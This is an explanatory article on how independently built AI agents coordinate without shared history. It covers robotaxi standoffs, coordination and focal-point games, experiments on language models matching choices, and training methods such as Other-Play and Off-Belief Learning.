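# Coordination between AI systems that do not know each other's preferences and share no history

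## What two agents lack when they meet as strangers

Coordination between strangers is a problem in multi-agent research, the branch of AI and game theory that studies decision-makers whose results depend on one another. In this field, an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a driverless car or a program that books meetings. Two agents are strangers when different developers built them and neither has encountered the other before. Such agents often stand to gain by acting compatibly, but to do so each needs to predict what the other will do, and they have no past encounters on which to base that prediction.

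Driverless taxis already have this problem. A video that circulated in October 2026 shows three of them stuck on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Waymo met a Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi, head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab got caught in the jam. The Waymo kept edging forward. The Cybercab reversed to make room and moved forward again several times, but the street stayed blocked. Each car ran its own company's software and could not communicate with the other brands. Human drivers would have settled it with a look or a wave. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, attributes the problem to the cars' training, which prepared them for the erratic habits of human drivers but not for other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way.

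Two agents from the same manufacturer can still fail to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two Waymos at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. Yielding works well with a human driver who takes the opening, but when both cars are equally cautious, they both wait.

### The narrow passage as a game

Hayler and colleagues turned the Waymo video into a small game. Two agents start at opposite ends of a strip of five tiles and have to swap places. The middle tile holds only one of them. On every turn both choose at the same moment whether to move left, move right or stay, and both lose a point for each turn the swap takes. A single turn at the bottleneck, with simplified payoffs, looks like this (the northbound car's payoff comes first in each cell):

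| | Southbound car goes | Southbound car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Northbound car goes** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Northbound car waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game. It has more than one equilibrium, meaning a combination of actions from which neither agent gains by changing its own action alone, and the agents do well only if they choose the same one. Here the two cars must take different actions, so both must follow the same plan, either "north first" or "south first". The payoffs give them no basis for choosing between the two plans.

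If the two cars run identical software that ignores direction, and that software always goes or always waits, they score 0 forever. If it goes with probability p, exactly one car goes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. With private coin tosses, the cars therefore take two turns on average to get through. If both cars can see the same coin, with heads for north and tails for south, they succeed on the first turn. This is called shared randomness, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of several AI agents fail, lists devices of this kind among the possible substitutes for a shared history. However, the cars must already agree on what heads and tails mean.

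In practice, each car would rather go first. If the payoffs for the good outcomes change from 1 each to 2 for the car that goes and 1 for the car that waits, the game is still a coordination game, but the cars now have a small conflict over which plan to follow. The survey argues that this conflict hardly matters for two cars on one road, because a collision would harm both far more than either could gain by getting slightly ahead. That seems right for collisions, but less obviously so for a standoff, where refusing to yield only causes a delay.

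### Unknown wants, unknown conventions, and knowledge that is not common

A stranger may fail at such a game because it does not know its partner's private preferences, meaning how much the partner values each possible outcome. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed cooperation as its own research field within AI, isolates this obstacle with a game in which two researchers, Row and Column, each pick a problem to work on.

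| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row picks D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column prefers problem C whatever Row does, and Row is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If Row knows Column's preference, it picks C too, and both get their best result. If Row does not know and treats Column's two choices as equally likely, picking C is worth 0.45 to Row on average and picking D is worth 0.5. Row then picks D while Column picks C, and both lose because Row lacks information about what Column wants, even though their interests do not conflict. To pick C, Row would need to believe that Column is more than about 52 percent likely to pick it.

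Two agents that know each other's preferences can still fail to coordinate if they follow different conventions. A convention is a way of acting or signalling that works because both sides follow it, though another would have worked as well, such as driving on the right. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment in which researchers gave two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 extra training. One learned the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned what the researchers described as the Indian practice of pulling left. Both copies aimed to let the ambulance through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs on a simulated road. The model without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. The models are old and the experimenters created the clash on purpose, so the results don't indicate how often real systems collide over conventions.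 They do show that the same training can prepare an agent better for its home environment and make it worse at coordinating with a stranger.

Two agents can fail to coordinate even when their conventions happen to match. Suppose two taxi companies have independently programmed their cars so that the one nearer to a gap between the parked cars backs into it, but neither company knows that the other uses this rule. The car farther from the gap cannot count on the other one to reverse, so it stops or starts to reverse itself. The cars lack common knowledge of the rule. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

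The Stag Hunt, a standard game that Dafoe and colleagues also use, shows why coordination can be difficult even when both agents know the rules and each other's preferences. Two hunters who both hunt stag get 1 each. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets −1.2, and one who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only for a hunter who thinks the chance that the partner will do the same is above 6 in 11, or about 55 percent. The partner is making the same calculation, so the first hunter's choice depends on what the partner expects it to do, which depends on what the partner thinks the first hunter expects, and so on with no natural stopping point.

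People do not reason through every level of that chain. Dafoe and colleagues think the infinite definition is probably too strong for humans and mention looser ones proposed by the political scientist Michael Chwe, such as confidence of over 90 percent at each level. They suggest that two or three levels may be enough in practice, and that people may treat eye contact as a shortcut to the whole chain because each person sees the other looking back. Two driverless cars have no equally simple act that both recognise as serving this purpose.

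Everyday coordination often relies on a weaker notion, common ground, which is what both sides know and can assume the other knows, such as the layout of the street, the meaning of ordinary words, or the fact that cars cannot drive through each other. Dafoe and colleagues point out that without any common ground, a signal is meaningless to its receiver. How much common ground a pair needs depends on the message. Scuba divers manage with a few hand signs, each with one exact meaning, while an open-ended conversation in American Sign Language requires a whole language.

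### What a shared past supplies

Agents with a shared history seldom notice these gaps, because the history fills them. Suppose the same two cars meet in the same street every morning. If the northbound car went first yesterday, that precedent lets both expect it to go first today. After a few weeks they may have a code, in which a flash of the headlights means "go ahead". The same flash is useless between strangers because other drivers use it as a warning to keep clear. Each car also builds a model of its partner and learns, for instance, that it creeps forward at junctions but always stops. Precedent and code replace a missing convention, and each car can use its model to predict the other's wants and habits. Common knowledge takes almost no extra effort, because both cars took part in every earlier meeting and each could observe that the other did.

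Dafoe and colleagues argue that keeping a good arrangement going is easier than reaching one, because agents who already have it know from experience that it works. Agents who have yet to reach it must imagine it together or find it by chance. They add that much actual cooperation depends on vocabularies, norms and precedents that developed over time. This is one reason they wanted the research done early, before the first widely deployed systems entrenched poor habits.

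Strangers have no code agreed beforehand, so they have to rely on clues, which are acts or visible features whose meaning a partner can work out from the situation. For example, a car that backs into a gap between parked cars opens the road. A car determined to go first would have little reason to do this, so the other car can infer that the first is yielding. A clue can also be an option that stands out enough for each agent to expect the other to choose it, which makes it a focal point. Both agents must be able to perceive a clue, and each must be able to expect the other to read it the same way. The Cybercab in Austin did reverse, but the jam continued. A video shot from the pavement doesn't show whether the other cars' software missed the clue or whether there was too little room to act on it.

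### Why a good score with oneself proves little

Developers usually train and test cooperative agents in self-play, where each agent is paired with a copy of itself. Cross-play instead tests agents by pairing them with others that were developed independently. Hayler and colleagues compute a pair's cross-play score by having the two agents play twice, with the roles swapped, and averaging the results.

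The narrow passage shows how much self-play and cross-play scores can differ. Developer A trains its cars against each other in simulation until they settle on "north first", while developer B's cars settle on "south first". Each fleet scores 1, the maximum, in self-play. In cross-play, both cars go when A's car is northbound and B's is southbound, and both wait when the roles are swapped, so they score 0 either way. Cars that tossed private coins would have averaged one half. The gap widens with the number of possible conventions. If k conventions work equally well and each developer's training settles on one at random, two developers match with probability 1/k, while the self-play score stays at 1 for any k.

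Developers trusted self-play largely because of games such as chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player game of this kind, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its payoff even when the opponent plays something else, so a developer can look for one without knowing who the opponent will be. An equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee in games with a common interest. Machine-learning researchers gave games of pure conflict a good deal of attention. Dafoe and colleagues sorted the citations that different fields made to multi-agent papers and found that about 10 to 15 percent of those from machine learning and reinforcement learning went to work on pure conflict, against 2 percent of those from economics.

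### Three research settings

Researchers have made the stranger problem tractable by holding part of it fixed, and they have done so in different ways.

In zero-shot coordination, agents must act well with an independently developed partner at their first meeting. They receive a common reward, so each knows what the other wants, but they do not know each other's conventions and cannot talk or retrain beforehand. Hayler and colleagues explain that the developers may agree in advance on a general learning rule, as long as it is not tailored to any particular game.

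In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins unfamiliar teammates and adapts to them. Its designer controls only that agent. The team normally has a common goal, but the newcomer must find out how its teammates pursue it. It still has time to do this by watching them and adjusting.

In coordination games with private preferences, the agents share a language and usually know which outcomes are possible. Two scheduling assistants, for example, both understand what "Tuesday afternoon" means, but neither knows how much the other's user cares which slot they pick. Talking may not reveal this, because each assistant might do better by exaggerating. Their messages are also often cheap talk, meaning that they are non-binding and sending them doesn't directly affect either side's payoff.

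| Setting | In place from the start | Missing | How the agents can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot coordination | One common reward, the rules of the game, perhaps a general learning rule | The partner's conventions | Reasoning or training before the meeting, and clues during it |
| Ad hoc teamwork | Usually a common goal, and time together | The teammates' ways of acting | Observation and adaptation |
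| Private preferences | A common language and a known set of outcomes | The partner's wants | Messages and revealing choices |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, which outlines research the foundation would like to support, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Strategic uncertainty is about what other agents will do, and includes not knowing their conventions. Structural uncertainty is about the private information they hold, such as their preferences. The foundation asks for work on few-shot coordination, in which agents have a handful of interactions to learn from. It does not expect to fund zero-shot work, because it considers few crucial coordination problems inherently zero-shot.

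The Austin jam partly supports the foundation's view. The cars had time for several moves, and their developers can change the software before the next meeting. A similar encounter in Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react* ended after five minutes. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points to split-second decisions and to cases where communication takes too many resources. Two cars merging at speed get only one attempt, and how rare such cases are matters less if a single failure means a crash.

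Each of the three settings removes one thing the agents could rely on and keeps others, and the survey notes that much work on cooperation in AI deals only with agents that have identical goals. These simplifications are convenient for experiments, but they hide how the gaps interact. In the headlights example, suppose a flash means "I want to go first" under one code and "you go first" under another. An agent that knows the code learns the partner's wish from the flash, and an agent that already knows the wish learns the code. An agent that knows neither, and thinks both codes and both wishes equally likely, is exactly as uncertain about the wish after the flash as before. So a method that handles unknown conventions when agents share rewards, and another that uncovers hidden preferences when agents use plain English, may both fail with a partner whose conventions and preferences are both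 unknown.

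## Choosing alike without exchanging a message

Two agents that cannot exchange a message may still choose alike if the situation offers a focal point, an idea that the economist Thomas Schelling developed. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not agreed on a meeting place. Working out where she would like to go doesn't help him, because each is trying to predict the other, as in the Stag Hunt. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

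Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he called an unscientific sample. When matching on heads or tails won a prize, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Most of those who had to meet someone in New York, with no place arranged, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. Schelling notes that his sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain why they chose the station. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who picked the house all met, while the four who picked a crossroads chose four different ones. So an option has to be unique as well as prominent. If a map shows three equally prominent houses, two people who each pick a house meet only one time in three.

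Schelling uses "clue" and "focal point" almost interchangeably, writing that most situations provide "some clue for coordinating behavior, some focal point for each person's expectation". Distinguishing the two is useful. If two commanders must choose the same border without talking, the river on their maps is the clue and the line along the river is the focal point. Schelling's clues also include alphabetical order, the status quo and the first offer in an interrupted negotiation. Some, such as the custom of naming heads before tails, depend on habits that a partner from elsewhere may not have.

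Extra information can weaken a clue. In one puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without talking, and most proposed $10 and $15. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most people on both sides chose an equal split instead, because there were now too many possible grounds for an unequal one.

### The probability of a match

If a fraction pᵢ of a population chooses option i, two random members both choose it with probability pᵢ², and they match on some option with probability Σ pᵢ². If 60 percent choose one option and 10 percent choose each of four others, two members match with probability 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, compared with 0.20 if everyone chose among the five at random. Schelling's heads-or-tails players match with probability of about 0.75, compared with 0.50 for people who toss coins.

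When partners come from two populations that choose option i with frequencies pᵢ and qᵢ, they match with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ. Suppose 60 percent of the first group choose option A and 10 percent choose each of the other four options, while the second group favours option B to the same degree. Two partners from the same group match with probability 0.40. A mixed pair matches with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.15, which is lower than the 0.20 from choosing at random. Mixed pairs match less often as each group chooses its favourite more consistently, and never match if both groups always do so.

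A pooled score can hide the fact that mixed pairs match less often than chance. In a large crowd with equal numbers from both groups, half the pairs are mixed and a quarter come from within each group. The overall matching rate is then 0.275, which is still above chance.

### How people find a focal point

One explanation, based on raw salience, is that some people pick whatever catches their eye or appeals to them, and others expect this and pick the same thing because they want to match. Level-k theory extends this idea to several levels of reasoning. A level-0 player follows raw inclination, and a player at each higher level, up to some fixed number, gives the best reply to a partner one level below. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player responds to a mixture of the lower levels.

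Team reasoning, an approach that Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, does not use the ladder. A team reasoner asks "what should the two of us do?", looks for the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it, and then does its part. Suppose four of five options are attractive and much alike, and the fifth is dull but different. People who simply pick what they like will spread out over the four attractive options. A team reasoner picks the fifth, because the rule "choose the odd one out" leads to a single option, while "choose a nice one" leaves four.

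Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two theories in one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham. They gave people lists of options and told them either to pick one, to guess what a partner would choose, or to coordinate with a partner. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) lists the average scores. Each score is the probability of matching multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. In Amsterdam people scored 1.12 when picking, 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating. If the coordinators had only predicted what their partners liked, they should have answered much as the guessers did, so their higher score suggests team reasoning. In Nottingham the scores were 1.20,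 1.98 and 2.18, so most of the increase was between picking and guessing.

Payoffs alone can also separate the theories. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) describes two games by Marco Faillo and colleagues in which two players had to choose the same one of three options. In the first game the options paid (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9). A level-k player above level 0 never picks the third, because the best reply at every level is one of the two players' favourites. Yet 69 percent of people picked it, presumably because it alone treats both players equally. In the second game the third option paid (9, 8). It was still the odd one out, and meeting there would pay each player at least 8, compared with an average of 4.75 if each chose at random between the other two. Only 5.6 percent picked it, so neither theory fits both games.

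Other evidence is just as mixed. Wolff (2017) recounts that Shaun Hargreaves Heap and colleagues could not fit one level-k model to hide-and-seek games, coordination games and games where players try to differ, assuming the same options were salient in all three. Vincent Crawford, who had helped build the hide-and-seek model, replied that coordination games should be explained by team reasoning anyway. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) tested a simpler rival to team reasoning, in which each player picks the option with the highest expected payoff against a partner assumed to choose at random. Their results did not fit this rival model.

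The dispute matters for strangers because the theories require different knowledge. A level-k agent needs to know its partner's raw inclinations, which it could have learned from a shared history. A team reasoner can coordinate without that knowledge, but only if both partners describe the options in the same way and think of the same rule.

### Conflicting interests and unknown payoffs

Schelling thought that focal points would survive a conflict of interest as long as both sides needed agreement more than they needed to win. In one of his games, player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both chose heads, and the prizes were reversed if both chose tails. Sixteen of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs chose heads. Most Bs accepted the smaller prize, as he stresses, but a randomly matched A and B would still agree only 58 percent of the time, not much better than if they had tossed coins. Agreement was more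 likely in a game where players could rely on a stronger convention, alphabetical order. Three players with the letters A, B and C each had to write all three letters in the same order as the others, and the player whose letter came first got the largest prize. Enough players wrote ABC that about 55 percent of random trios would agree, compared with 1 in 36 if everyone wrote a random order.

He also tried a game with private preferences. Two players had to pick the same letter out of five, and each knew only his own prizes. One of them had proposed R, his best letter, before the organiser cut off communication. Five of the eight proposers and eight of the nine recipients chose R, since the proposal was the only clue both players had. In a variant, one player knew both lists of prizes and the other knew only his own. Most people then chose the letter that was best for the less informed player,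 because his list was the only one both players could see.

Focal points did less well in later experiments. Crawford and colleagues found that payoff differences as small as two percent could push matching below the random rate. Level-k theory offers an explanation. Suppose two players each get 11 at their favourite meeting point and 10 at the other, their favourites differ, and each is first inclined to choose their own. A level-1 player expects the partner to insist and so gives way, while a level-2 player expects the partner to give way and so insists. Two players at the same level therefore choose different points, just as the two Waymos failed to coordinate when each tried to yield. Random pairs from a population of mixed levels match at most half the time, no better than the cars that tossed private coins.

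Isoni and colleagues suspected that laboratory games exaggerate this effect by showing everyone's payoffs on the screen. In real life people rarely know exactly what an agreement is worth to the other side, so they might focus less on the conflict and more on the clue. In the experiment, 118 students at the University of East Anglia each played 30 scenarios without feedback. Every scenario showed a board with two discs and a base for each player. The players claimed discs separately, and each received the value of what they claimed unless their claims overlapped, in which case both got nothing. In half the scenarios one disc lay near each base, so both players could follow the rule "take the near one". In the other half the discs were equally far from both bases. The table gives the average probability that a player's claims were compatible with those of the other participants.

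| What the players knew | Disc values to each player | One disc near each base | Discs equally far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both discs worth the same | £10 and £10 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| All values, with opposite favourites | £10 and £11 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| All values, with opposite favourites | £5 and £16 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Only their own values | £10 and £11 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Only their own values | £5 and £16 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
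| Neither player's values | £10 and £11 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neither player's values | £5 and £16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Players who knew only their own values did no better than players who could see the conflict, and slightly worse in the £10 and £11 games. Their private information could not help them match, and using it lowered their expected earnings. If both take the near disc, they always succeed and earn £10.50 each on average. If each takes the disc worth more to them, they succeed half the time and earn £8 on average in the £5 and £16 games, or £5.50 in the £10 and £11 games. Yet 82 percent of those who claimed a single disc in the £5 and £16 games chose the more valuable one.

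The players who knew no values could go only on position, so their game was logically the same as the one with equal values. They still fell well short of 0.80. Isoni and colleagues speculate that the mere possibility of a conflict weakened the players' sense of being a team, or that the more complicated game led to more errors. Two agents with private preferences most resemble the players who each knew only their own values, and for those players the clue added just four percentage points. However, a developer could instruct an agent to disregard its own payoffs when they cannot help it match, which people apparently find difficult.

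### Language models with copies of themselves

Copies of a language model can coordinate more easily than strangers, because whatever stands out to one copy is likely to stand out to the other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well copies coordinate by running 13 models through about 53,000 one-shot games without communication. In every game, the players were all copies of one model and were told so. The researchers also rotated the names of the actions, so that a habit of choosing the first one would not look like coordination. A score of 0 means that the copies did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, meaning the worst equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy. The best joint outcome scores 1 and the worst −1.

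In the two-player games, where each model played a copy of itself, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored perfectly in five of seven types of game and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. The other eleven models, all small and open-weight, did fairly well when both copies gained by acting alike, but several failed when the copies had to act differently. Gemma 3 12B and two related models scored below −0.5 in those games, close to the worst possible result. The researchers explain that identical reasoning leads both copies to the same action and gives them no way to divide the roles.

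That cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna did well in these games too. Two agents that follow the same random strategy cannot beat the symmetric equilibrium, so its copies must have used some difference between them. The most likely difference is that the experimenters had made one copy Player 1 and the other Player 2. Two strangers in a street have no such numbering unless something in the situation provides one.

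Larger groups did worse. With two teams of two or three agents each and three actions to choose from, nearly all scores fell to the equilibrium level or below. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so the results don't show whether they would have failed too.

Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested a more practical task. Two to six robots, each directed by its own copy of the same model, had to reach different goals on a 20-by-20 grid. The copies ranked the goals and exchanged these rankings once. When more than one robot wanted the same goal, each copy separately named the robot that should have it. Seven models played 100 maps five times each and produced 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two robots. Copies of five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt in more than 90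 percent of conflicts. The rates ranged from 60.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0 percent for Gemma 4 12B, whereas two robots tossing coins would agree half the time.

These conflicts usually had a best answer. In the paper's example, robot 1 is 3 steps from the contested goal and 5 from the alternative, while robot 2 is 4 and 8 steps away. If robot 2 gets the contested goal, both robots arrive within 5 steps. If robot 1 gets it, the team needs 8. The prompt contained the payoffs, which were the same for all robots, so a copy could agree with its partners just by finding the best outcome, which is a different skill from choosing among equally good options. For every model, the team's average finishing time was shorter than under a fixed rule that gave the goal to the robot with the lowest number.

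The experimenters also made agreement easier than it would be between strangers. They told the models that their partners were identical to them, and used a setting that removes nearly all randomness from the answers. Each copy received the same description of the conflict, except for which robot it was answering for. Different models might still agree when the payoffs clearly favor one robot, since finding it takes only arithmetic, but the study did not pair different models.

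### Models with other models and with people

Aharon and colleagues tested something closer to coordination between strangers. They asked more than 20 models the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, 90 times per question and with the options in three different orders, and told each model only that its partner was "another LLM". Their main results pool the answers of seven open-weight models from three families (Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss). If each model contributed equally, about 65 percent of the pairs in this pool combine models from different families. When the task was to coordinate, the pooled models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

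Models scored higher within a single family than in the mixed pool. On the Nottingham questions, the Llama models scored 2.50 and the Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people. Aharon and colleagues found that restricting the pool to one family generally raised matching because it made the answers less varied. This would be expected if each family is fairly consistent but favours different options from the others. However, the pooled score doesn't measure how often a Llama model matches a Qwen model, because it also counts pairs from the same family and even pairs of answers from the same model.

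Some failures occurred because models relied on clues their partner could not see. Models often chose the first option on the list, although the order changed from run to run. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B produced increasingly elaborate arguments but often still chose the first option.

People and models can also each agree among themselves on different answers. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people who tried to coordinate mostly chose Florida. Models prompted to choose the option most unlike the others almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models scored 2.86 and the people 2.88, so members of each group matched one another almost equally well.

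When the researchers mixed people's answers to the Nottingham questions with those of GPT-oss-120B, the coordination score fell by 0.87, from about 2.18 to 1.31. If the mixture was half and half, the pooled scores imply that pairs of a person and the model scored about 1.03 at most, which is practically chance. That maximum assumes the model's own answers were completely scattered. If they were more consistent, mixed pairs did worse than chance.

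Telling the models to answer as someone from Nottingham raised their scores among themselves to the human level or above. But a mixed group of people and GPT-oss-120B still scored 0.49 lower than people alone. The model's answers were sometimes too specific to Nottingham. For example, it often chose 1978, when the football club Nottingham Forest won the league, from a list of years that included 2000, while people guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000.

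The same model did much better with people when the clue was a position on a board. In a bargaining game similar to Isoni and colleagues' discs, each player assigned every disc to one side or the other. If the players agreed, the one assigned the disc earned its value. If they disagreed, both lost a fifth of its value. Aharon and colleagues matched GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of university students. Together they earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two students. A simple program that gave every disc to the nearest player did even better, earning about 66 points with the students when it played the same side as the model. Distances on the board were common ground for the students and their partner, who could use them without knowing anything about Nottingham.

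## Training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions

Some situations offer no focal point, so researchers have looked for training methods that keep agents from settling on one of several arbitrary conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) introduced a small game, Cat and Dog, that shows what such a method has to achieve.

### The Cat and Dog game

Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob can't see it because there is a barrier in the way. Alice has three options:

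- She can quit, which ends the game and pays 1.
- She can pay 5 to remove the barrier and show Bob the animal.
- She can signal with a light, on or off, at no cost.

If Alice hasn't quit, Bob then guesses the animal or quits. A right guess earns 10, a wrong guess loses 10, and quitting earns 0.5. Alice and Bob share all gains and losses, so each knows exactly what the other wants.

If Alice shows the animal, Bob guesses correctly and they earn 10 − 5 = 5. If she uses the light and Bob reads it as she intended with probability p, they earn 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. In general, if a right guess earns R, a wrong one loses L and showing the animal costs c, the light is better only when p is above 1 − c/(R + L). The less it costs to show the animal, the surer Alice must be that Bob will read the light as she intends. In a similar card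 game in Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022), a right guess wins $5 and showing the card costs $1. If a wrong guess wins nothing, the threshold is 0.8.

For strangers, p is 0.5, well below these thresholds, because "on for cat" and "on for dog" work equally well as codes. A guess based on the light therefore earns 0 on average, and Bob does better to quit for 0.5. Alice could have earned more than that by quitting herself, so with a stranger she should show the animal.

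Self-play instead leads agents to an arbitrary light code, because an agent paired with its own copy can earn 10 with either code. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten independent self-play runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the others −10. Level-k reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to act at random, so she sees no point in giving up points to inform him, and she quits. In the experiment, agents at higher levels switched from quitting to arbitrary light codes and never learned to show Bob the animal.

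### Averaging over relabelled partners

Other-Play, an earlier method by much the same group, changes the objective used in self-play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, start from the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In Cat and Dog, one symmetry swaps "cat" and "dog" in what the players see and in what Bob can guess, but leaves the light unchanged. This swap turns the code "on for cat" into "on for dog".

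Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average payoff when Alice follows strategy π₁ and Bob follows π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is Bob's strategy after the relabelling. The draw includes the trivial symmetry that changes nothing. With the two symmetries described here, the scores are:

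| Joint plan | Bob's labels unchanged | Bob's "cat" and "dog" swapped | Other-Play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on for cat | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Light on for dog | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Show the animal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alice quits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The training program draws a new relabelling for each player before every practice game, so the two copies play the same game with different labels. An arbitrary code then fails as often as it works, and the agents learn to avoid it. Developers can add this step to any self-play method.

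The same paper gives an example in which Other-Play finds a focal point from the payoffs alone. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two independently trained agents match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever and earn 0.9, because its payoff distinguishes it from the others however the levers are relabelled. Like the team reasoners, they pick the odd one out, although no one programmed them to look for it.

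Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. The rules treat all card colours alike, so the researchers used colour swaps as the symmetries. Other-Play raised one self-play method's average cross-play score from 2.5 to 15.3 out of 25, but some arbitrary conventions remained. For example, one agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play does not penalise this convention, because it stays the same when colours are swapped.

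### Choosing among equally good solutions

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play was the best learning rule developers could agree on if they shared no labels. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that this argument relied on the hidden assumption that the Other-Play objective has only one best solution.

Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. The agents gain 1 in each round if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first pull before making its second. In the first round they can only pull at random. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their first pull or both switching to the other lever. Each plan earns 0.5 on average, and both are optimal under Other-Play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, a match in the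 first round guarantees a mismatch in the second. Such a pair averages −0.5, which is worse than pulling at random in both rounds.

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a shared tie-breaking rule and proved that the result is optimal when developers share no labels. In their experiments, each simulated developer trained up to 32 candidates and kept the one that a fixed, randomly generated neural network scored highest. They were dissatisfied with this solution because every developer has to use the same random network, which is itself an arbitrary convention. A preference for simple strategies would be easier to justify, and it would favour repeating over switching. They therefore proposed letting developers agree on general ideas but not on random seeds, parameters or code. They admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

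If developers share only ideas, a method must also work when each developer programs it differently. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative card game. The versions differed in details such as network design and learning-rate schedule. The researchers discarded the 11 versions that played poorly even with their own copies. Among the rest, agents from different versions scored an average of 4.85 together, almost the same as the 4.89 for separately trained agents from one version. This is encouraging, but one team made all the versions by varying the settings of one basic algorithm, and versions from separate companies would probably differ more.

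### Reading only the evidence in an action

Off-Belief Learning deals with arbitrary codes by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The developer fixes a reference policy, usually one that chooses every action at random. Before each action, the agent estimates the hidden facts as if the reference policy had chosen all past actions. It then picks the best action given that estimate, assuming that from then on everyone will play well and interpret actions in the same way.

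In Cat and Dog, an Alice who acted at random would turn on the light equally often for a cat and for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light and quits for a reward of 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the animal whatever her reasons were. Alice can predict both responses, so she expects 0.5 from the light, 1 from quitting and 5 from showing the animal, and she shows it. Researchers call such a policy grounded because it uses only what the action itself reveals.

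Unlike level-k reasoning, Off-Belief Learning treats only the partner's past actions as random. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to keep acting at random, whereas an Off-Belief Alice expects him to use what she shows him. In the experiment with ten runs, Off-Belief agents earned 5 both with themselves and with each other.

Hu and colleagues proved that the method has exactly one solution for a given reference policy. The agent chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where Q(a) is the action's expected payoff under the two assumptions about past and future, and T is a small positive number that controls how often the agent picks inferior actions. The reference policy alone determines what the last player to move believes, and therefore how that player chooses. That in turn determines how the player before chooses, and so on back to the first move. Two developers who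 use the same reference policy and the same T should therefore end up with the same agent, without knowing the game's symmetries.

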